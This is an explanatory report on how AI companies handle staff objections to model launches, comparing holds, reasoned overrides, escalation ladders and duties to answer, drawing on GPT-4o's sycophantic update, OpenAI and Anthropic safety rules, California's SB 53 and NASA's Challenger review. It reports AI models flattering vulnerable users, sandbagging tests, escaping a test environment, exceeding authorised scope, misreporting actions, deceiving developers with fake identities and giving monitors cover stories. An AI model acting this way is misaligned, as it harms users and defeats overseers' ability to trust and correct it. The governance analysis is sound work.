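# Time-limited holds, reasoned overrides and duties to answer objections before an AI launch

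## Why do launch objections need something between being ignored and a veto?

Before an AI company releases a new model, or a new version of an old one, its staff test it and somebody decides whether to release it. Occasionally, a tester thinks it should not be released. An objection is a recorded statement, by a named or anonymous person, that a planned launch should not go ahead as it stands. Some objections include a measurement, such as the model's score on a test it failed. Others rest on judgement or experience, with no measurement yet. These unquantified concerns are harder to handle because the objector cannot prove the danger and nobody else can rule it out.

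A company has two simple ways to handle an unquantified concern about a launch. The decision owner (the named person who makes the launch decision and has to answer for it afterwards) can note the concern and launch anyway, or the company can give the objector a veto that nobody else in the process can override. Several arrangements between these two make an objection harder to dismiss without letting it settle the matter. OpenAI had none of them visibly in place in April 2025, when it had to decide whether to release an update that its own testers disliked but could not find fault with.

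### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes four kinds of check that a candidate model went through before launch.

Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In spot checks, known inside OpenAI as "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model at length and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models, staff added tests for severe risks such as bioweapons, and red teaming, in which people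 attack a model to find its faults. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Of the four, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch.

The April candidate combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. The offline evaluations still looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based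 on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff knew the winning candidate as "HH" and that users in the test were more likely to come back to it daily.

However, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between the good scores and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it decided to launch.

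The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to soften the effect. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then users had posted many examples. In one collected by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

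OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". The testers had been right, but their warning was vague. By the company's account, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem, though the article doesn't say when. OpenAI also concedes that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both accounts can be true if people named the problem in conversation but never recorded it as a finding against this particular launch, in which case part of the failure was in the recording.

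It is hard to say how much damage the missed warning did. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, so the rollback removed only the most recent part of the problem. The Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases span months and several versions of the model, so nobody can attribute them to the few days when HH was live.

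OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the A/B tests looked good. That is a reasonable response to this one failure. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog commentary on the post-mortem, likewise thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. But the promise does not say whose signal counts, how strong it has to be, how long the block lasts or who may lift it, and it is hard to apply without those details. Three months later, Georgetown Law also pointed out that outsiders had no way to check whether the company had carried out its fixes.

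### Why the number wins

There was some commercial pressure behind the decision, but a launch meeting without it could well have gone the same way. Lambert (2025), a researcher who works on this kind of training, estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a company has on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release. Here nearly all of them were favourable, and the one unfavourable signal had no scale to measure it on. "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" Lambert writes. Engineers spend their working lives improving measurable scores, and he argues that trusting what they can measure over a gut check is at the core of what they do.

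Experiments have found something like this in people generally. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments in which more than 23,000 participants chose between two options with opposite strengths. In one experiment, 2,000 people played a manager deciding which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance in the firm, and the other was more likely to stay. When both qualities appeared as percentages, 27.9% of participants picked the engineer more likely to advance. When both appeared in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was.

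Participants had a key that gave a percentage for each phrase, such as 95% for "almost certain". The words therefore carried the same information as the numbers, but people still gave the words less weight. In a further experiment, this bias was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, regardless of their actual skill. If that holds outside the experiments, the staff of an AI company are unlikely to be immune.

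Unlike the descriptions in these experiments, "felt slightly off" comes with no key for interpreting it, so a careful person should give it less weight than a well-run test. Lambert notes that odd-seeming models are common, and that testers can find it very hard to say what is off, or even whether anything is. His example is Claude 3.7, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which many programmers still thought worse than its predecessor because of strange behaviour, though the faults were minor. Some discount on the testers' unease was therefore fair. But Chang and colleagues give reason to expect a further discount, which would apply even if the concern were as informative as the scores.

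In this case the scores were actively misleading. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. About half the chatbots were designed to be sycophantic. People who talked to a sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a 9% gain in rated quality. The chatbots were built for the study, so the results do not measure HH, but they do explain how an A/B test based on approval and return visits could have made HH's defect look like a merit. Testing more users, or testing for longer, would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

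### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is the delay of a safe launch, and a missed alarm is a launch that goes ahead despite a concern that was right. A company that ignores every objection from its staff never delays a safe launch because of an objection, but it has a missed alarm every time an objector is right. If it instead gives every objector a veto, it has no missed alarms among the launches that drew an objection, but it has a false alarm for every safe launch that drew one. This is true however good or bad the objectors' judgement is.

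*Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, works out the general form of the trade-off. Two fallible reviewers each approve a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the lower probability p₂. If one approval is enough, a good project passes with probability p₁(2 − p₁) and a bad one with probability p₂(2 − p₂). If both must approve, those probabilities drop to p₁² and p₂². Requiring both approvals therefore stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

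As an invented example, suppose two reviewers each independently approve 80% of good launches and 30% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, 96% of good launches and 51% of bad ones go out. If both must approve, the figures fall to 64% and 9%. The difference comes entirely from launches on which the reviewers split, as the metrics and the testers did over GPT-4o. A split is weak evidence that a launch is bad, because reviewers split on 42% of bad launches but also on 32% of good ones. If 90% of candidates are good, about 87% of splits are over good launches. On these assumptions, a company that can only launch or cancel should launch when its reviewers disagree, unless a bad launch costs nearly seven times what a good one earns.

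So OpenAI's choice was less foolish than it looked a week later, and letting any single objection block a launch would be a poor lesson to draw from it. That rule performs worse as more people hold a veto. If twenty reviewers each clear a good launch 95% of the time and err independently, all twenty will clear it only 36% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because colleagues talk to one another and use the same tests, so their errors are not independent. But it would still fall with each added veto. Sah and Stiglitz add, in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), that group decisions also take hours of work and cause delay.

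In their model, a reviewer accepts or rejects a project once and for all, but a company can postpone a software launch and carry it out next week, which makes a false alarm less harmful than a lost project. It can also undo some launches, such as a change to a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI did within days. That makes a missed alarm less harmful too, although a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them. More importantly, when reviewers disagree, ignoring the objection and obeying it both settle the matter at once, so nobody learns which reviewer was right.

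### Four arrangements in between

An escalation ladder is a fixed sequence of people to whom an unresolved objection passes, ideally with a time limit at each step. The objector has to explain the concern so that someone who has never used the model can understand it, and has to be willing to go over a manager's head. The decision owner has to accept that someone more senior may take over the decision. At OpenAI, someone did make a decision of some kind after hearing about the testers' unease, but the post-mortem gives no indication of who that was or how senior they were.

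With a time-limited hold, an objection pauses the launch until a set date, when the pause ends unless someone with authority renews it. Much depends on the expiry default, which determines whether the launch proceeds or the decision goes to someone more senior if nobody has acted by then. During the hold, the objector has to find out what is wrong, which includes turning any vague worry into something testable. The decision owner has to accept the delay. A hold of a few days might have been enough for GPT-4o, since users identified the fault over a weekend. But ChatGPT's entire public was trying the model at once, and a few testers might have been able to say only that it seemed "off" after the same two days.

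Under a reasoned override, the decision owner keeps the power to launch despite an objection, but must first write down the reasons and sign them. This is a form of comply or explain, a type of rule that lets someone depart from a recommendation if they state their reasons. The objector only has to record the objection and accept that it may be overridden. Nearly all the burden falls on the decision owner, whose reasons a colleague can compare with what happened in a later look-back review. OpenAI's post-mortem does give a reason for the launch, the positive signals from users, but it came after the rollback and uses "we" instead of naming a decision owner. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had been accountable for authorising the release.

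The lightest of the four is a duty to answer. The objector must put the concern on the record, and the decision owner or a delegate must read it and reply, even if the reply is a refusal. Even this duty would have changed another episode at OpenAI that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. Safety researchers there had worked with a team at MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports came in of how severely some users had been affected. The study's critics may have been right about its design, but with a duty to answer, they would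 have had to say so in a reply that the researchers could contest.

The four arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody answers an objection. The launch goes ahead if the company can ignore objections, but stays blocked if objectors hold a veto.

| Arrangement | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation ladder | The person on the current step | The time limit for that step | The objection passes to the next person; with no time limit, it sits where it is |
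| Time-limited hold | Someone with authority to renew it | The hold's end date | The expiry default applies: the launch proceeds, or the matter moves up the ladder |
| Reasoned override | The decision owner | Before the launch | The launch waits |
| Duty to answer | The decision owner or a delegate | The reply date, if the rule sets one | The concern stays on record as unanswered, and the launch can still proceed unless the rule says otherwise |

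A company can also combine these mechanisms. When a hold expires, for example, the objection might move up an escalation ladder, and once it reaches the top, the company could launch only with a signed override. The objector then gets a few days and a hearing, and the company can still launch if one person is willing to sign the decision.

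## What do AI developers' rules do with an objection today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. They wrote these rules for catastrophic risks, and neither set includes a procedure specifically for objecting to a launch. An employee who wants to stop a launch has to use procedures meant for other purposes, such as commenting on a risk assessment or reporting a policy breach.

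An invented case helps show how far those procedures go. After several days with a new model, a tester suspects that it is underperforming in safety tests so that it looks less capable than it is. The only evidence is a few odd conversations, and the launch is ten days away.

### OpenAI's advisers and the "filibuster" clause

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that flatters its users falls far below that threshold, so the framework did not help the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off.

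OpenAI gives priority to the severe harms it can measure. It closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A capability must meet five criteria to join this list, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. Capabilities that might cause severe harm but fail one of the criteria go on a second list, for further research.

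The tester's worry, called sandbagging, is on the second list. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautiously high estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. The tester's suspicion could therefore change how the company interprets its test results, if someone with influence over those results takes it seriously.

Before a launch, OpenAI staff report on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. If the group is confident in the safeguards, it recommends deployment. Otherwise it can ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

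A request for further evaluation is the closest thing in these rules to a hold, but it has no end date and cannot stop a launch. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the group's advice and accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

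That clause is reasonable because, without it, an advisory group could block a launch indefinitely by never finishing its review or by raising a worry that no test could settle. But the clause also lets leadership bypass the group when its advice is likely to be unwelcome, and the decision rules don't require leadership to explain why. Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who keeps recommending delay therefore has some reason to worry about reappointment, though there is no public evidence that anyone has lost a seat this way.

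The board sits above leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". The committee may look into a dispute between the advisory group and the chief executive, but the rules do not require anyone to refer one and set no deadline, so the model may already be public by the time the board hears of the dispute.

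OpenAI's framework does not give individual employees a right to put an objection to the advisory group. They can report potential violations of the framework, or concerns "about its implementation", through a separate Raising Concerns Policy. "Implementation" is broad enough that the tester could argue it covers launching without looking into signs of sandbagging. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating possible noncompliance, but the framework doesn't promise the employee a reply or a pause in the launch. The tester can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

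OpenAI does more to put reasons in writing. It documents the advisory group's reasoning and commits to publishing its own reasons for going ahead with major deployments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European rules, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. A colleague doing a look-back review could check whether any of those conditions had occurred. But OpenAI writes the justification whether or not anybody objected, and the justification does not have to mention an objection or carry a particular person's signature, so it is only part of a reasoned override.

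In the same document, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It could act on this doubt because it had already defined the threshold and the safeguards that go with it. Someone who objects over a risk with no defined threshold does not get the same benefit of the doubt.

### Anthropic's two routes

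The tester's comments would go further up the company under Anthropic's rules, though perhaps not in time. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify their risks.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report. The company then asks staff for feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment or further development. They then share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board and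 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic's board receives the tester's feedback with the report, even if the chief executive thinks the feedback is wrong, so the tester doesn't have to bypass a manager. OpenAI's framework has nothing equivalent. However, Anthropic does not commit to answering the feedback, and the board and the trust normally see it only after the two executives have approved the report.

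The one exception applies when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic thus doesn't trust two executives to judge this kind of argument alone. It could adopt a similar rule for serious internal dissent, but at present the strength of the staff's disagreement doesn't affect who has to approve the report.

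The larger difficulty for the tester is the timetable. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so ten days before a launch there may be no draft to comment on. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not extend its feedback procedure for Risk Reports to these analyses. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, so the tester knows whom to approach, but what happens to the objection then depends on the officer.

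The other route is for reports of noncompliance, where Anthropic's promises are much firmer. Staff can report anonymously or by name and choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk.

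All of this applies only to breaches of the policy. The tester could report Anthropic for skipping a required step, but would have no breach to report if Anthropic followed every step and was about to release a model that the tester considered dangerous. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes in its analysis that the noncompliance policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic deals with other misconduct and violations of law elsewhere. In February 2026, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a way for employees to make informal enquiries about possible violations. This should help someone who isn't sure whether a rule has been broken, but it is less useful to someone who objects to a release knowing that it breaks no rule.

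The difference between the two routes became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An employee who objected that Anthropic had passed a level without the safeguards was alleging a breach. The current policy has fewer fixed requirements of this kind. Anthropic now sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do, but declines to promise that it will do so alone, because a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace of development. A similar complaint would now often be a disagreement with a risk assessment, and would go through the feedback route, where nobody has to investigate it.

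The old thresholds were less clear-cut than that comparison suggests. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So when Anthropic could not settle a doubt by measurement, it set out its reasoning for others to examine, which is most of what a reasoned override requires.

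The current policy also requires a limited look-back review. If Anthropic starts using certain high-risk models internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This review is useful, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to internal use.

### Changes since 2025

OpenAI is replacing its framework too, though it does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In that breach, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and attacked a platform that AI developers use to share models. There was also early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two danger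 levels.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level under the existing framework. By the end of that month, OpenAI was calling for more documentation earlier in the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this practice, which would give objectors a written argument to challenge well before launch.

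It has become less clear who inside OpenAI would hear an objection. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior people in existing teams lead on separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leads all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

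Whether this is bad for objectors is debatable. The Next Web raises the concern that no single team now has the whole picture, and that the experts who judge the risks sit inside the teams that ship the product. But the article also says that colleagues may file warnings with a central team instead of acting on them, and that experts who work beside the engineers may notice more. The Safety Advisory Group is formally a separate body and keeps its role. For the tester with the odd conversations, the change matters mainly because sandbagging is neither a biological nor a cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI has not made clear which lead would be responsible for it.

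Outside assessments go out of date quickly because the rules are changing so fast. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers from the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including rules for go/no-go decisions and escalation. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores are low, but they are based on documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its document suggests. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and then amended it four times, so its score no longer describes the rules it follows. OpenAI's score is less dated because the company still applied its April 2025 framework to Astra.

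### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, comes closer to a duty to answer than the companies' own rules do. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting danger. It must send whoever made a report a monthly update on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

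An employee's concern can qualify even if it is unproven and unquantified. The law requires only a good-faith belief that the information points to a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to a violation of the Act.

However, many concerns would not qualify because of their subject. In the document it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that encourages thousands of unhappy people in their delusions could do a great deal of harm without causing an incident of that size. The channel is also open only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people who tested GPT-4o's tone might not have been eligible to use it, and even if they were, they would have had trouble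 fitting their concern into its terms.

The invented tester does better, since a model that hides dangerous capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe. But the launch is ten days away, so the first monthly update might arrive nearly three weeks after the launch, and the directors might not see the report until even later. The channel does not stop the launch in the meantime. The company can also satisfy the duty by reporting what it has done, even if it has done nothing, without explaining why it thinks the tester is wrong.

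The other measures do less for an individual objector:

- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to document why they consider a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's written justification serves this purpose. The code also treats staff being able to challenge decisions, and internal reports leading to appropriate action, as signs of a healthy attitude to risk. These are examples of good practice, and the code sets no deadline for a reply.
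- New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in making large developers publish safety rules and report serious incidents, but it does not appear to include the monthly update to employees.
- The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a rule on objections, but the commitments that Reuters described do not.

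None of these measures covers the most ordinary launch objection, in which a staff member thinks a release that is legal and follows company policy will hurt people, but not catastrophically.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to Astra planned for October. Reports differ on how final this was. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release the model, while the Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes a delay. Both reports are consistent with Jackson (2026), who writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had dropped this version but would build later ones on the same base model.

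According to Japan Today, OpenAI acted on concerns "voiced by its researchers", whom the article does not name. Jain said publicly that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of how it reported its actions.

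None of these accounts identifies who made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated, and Jain may only have announced it. It is also not public whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the launch or whether anybody argued for going ahead. The published process worked as written if the advisers objected and leadership agreed. If leadership acted first, the episode is evidence of leadership's caution but shows little about the process.

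Either way, OpenAI accepted a real disadvantage. The announcement came the day before its annual developers' conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company acting only for show would have had good reason to wait a few days.

But unlike the GPT-4o testers, these researchers had test scores and an earlier model to compare them with. OpenAI was also unusually ready to listen at the time. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. The cancelled launch is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will act on a concern backed by test scores when it is under public pressure, but weak evidence of how it would treat a tester who reported a few odd conversations without that pressure.

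Comparing a new model with an earlier one will catch a decline, but it will also pass a new model that is exactly as bad as the old one. Jackson points out that on the day OpenAI shelved the update, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, Astra had created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, and it carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Such a comparison does not help an objector who thinks the old model should never have been released.

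Jackson mainly objects to OpenAI making the decision at all. He thinks governments should be able to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to launch and rivals ready to take advantage of any delay. A regulator would be under less commercial pressure than a chief executive, but it would still depend on the company's staff to report problems that the tests missed. Outside approval would therefore not remove the need for a way to handle staff objections.

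### Fears about models that are still internal

A broader objection surfaced in November in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

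The sources are anonymous and the article gives no figure for "many", so it is hard to tell how widespread these views are. The article also does not establish whether the employees had raised their fears through any internal channel. Some of the concern has been expressed openly. Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, wrote in September that the pace of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

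This objection is awkward for the companies' rules because it rests on doubts about the tests themselves. According to Mills, researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, good test results are no longer reassuring, and a company that asks the objector for a measurement is asking for evidence that the objector thinks nobody can trust. But someone who holds this view could object to every future model on the same grounds, and no test result would answer them, so a company that gave way each time would never release another model.

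OpenAI's research list includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and, separately, models that undermine the safeguards placed on them. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, because those systems might manipulate the research. These provisions cover how a company assesses a model, but they do not settle what it owes an employee who has read the assessment and still disagrees.

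The two companies' replies to Axios were also about their own conduct. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic has since introduced one fixed delay, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but it applies whether or not anyone has objected.

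The table compares the two companies' published rules with the four arrangements. "In part" means that the company has some of the necessary procedures but has not linked them to objections.

| Arrangement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation ladder | In part: the advisory group reports to leadership and the board may reverse a decision, but disputes do not move up automatically and there are no time limits | In part: feedback on a Risk Report goes to two executives, then to the board and the trust, but the policy sets out no such route for an objection to a single launch |
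| Time-limited hold | Lacks: the advisory group can ask for more evaluation, but leadership can decide without it | Unstated: the company says that it may pause, but does not let an objection trigger a pause |
| Reasoned override | In part: OpenAI writes down why it accepts a model's risks, but need not address objections or name a signatory | In part: two identifiable executives approve a written case that the benefits justify the risks, but they need not address the feedback |
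| Duty to answer | Unstated in the framework; SB 53 requires monthly updates on the reports it covers | Unstated for feedback; Anthropic must investigate noncompliance reports, and SB 53 requires monthly updates on the reports it covers |

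## How does an escalation ladder get an objection to someone who can decide?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule requiring unresolved objections to a launch to go to people who could stop it. In 1986 NASA had four levels of review before every space shuttle flight, but an objection to launching Challenger got no further than the second level from the bottom. NASA has since built a formal ladder for escalating disagreements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has an older one.

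### The night before Challenger

The reviews began at Level IV, where contractors certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready to fly. NASA's project managers (Level III) checked those parts, the programme manager (Level II) checked the whole vehicle, and the associate administrator for space flight (Level I) chaired the final review. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, as a matter of procedure, NASA had followed these steps.

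On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the temperature at the launch site could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings slower to seal the booster joints against hot gas. At 5:45 p.m. they raised this with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, recommended alerting Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, did not alert him.

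On a second call that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. People kept asking Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern. He recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* that he couldn't, because he had already shown them all his data and had been trying to get more since October. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

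At that point Thiokol had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching. Four executives then decided without them, after one of the four told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The executives returned to the call and recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

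Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, phoned Aldrich about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the O-ring concern was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, killing its crew of seven. Aldrich, Associate Administrator Jesse Moore and the launch director all said they had not known that Thiokol had objected.

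The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified similarly, though anyone in his position would have had reason to say so after the accident. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the accident. It shows that even a manager who thought the engineers were wrong was unwilling to overrule their company.

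NASA's escalation ladder had enough levels, but engineers could escalate an objection only through the managers whose judgement they were questioning. Any of those managers could declare the matter settled and then did not have to report it. Mulloy had already waived a formal launch constraint, imposed because of O-ring damage, for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing.

### NASA's Formal Dissent process

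NASA (2020) describes its present-day remedy, the Formal Dissent, in a governance handbook that was amended in 2023 and had a printed expiry date of January 2025. A Formal Dissent is a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for more senior managers to review. Team members who dislike a decision can either agree to support it fully or dissent. An earlier guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, excludes complaints such as "I disagree but I can live with it", but lets the dissenter judge whether an issue is serious enough. In 1986 Reinartz made that judgement for the engineers. NASA also expects a dissent to rest on data, which would be a hard condition for someone in Boisjoly's position to meet.

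The dissenter has to ask for the disagreement to go through the process. Both sides then write a joint memo with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. According to NASA, other programmes had found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and often settled it before it went higher. If the memo doesn't settle it, the two sides present it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In urgent cases they can present the same points orally and do the paperwork later.

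Whoever decides must send the decision in writing to the dissenter and to the managers who received notice. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with how managers handled the dispute, can appeal one level at a time, up to the NASA Administrator. Managers who reject a dissent on appeal must explain why to the dissenter and to the people above them.

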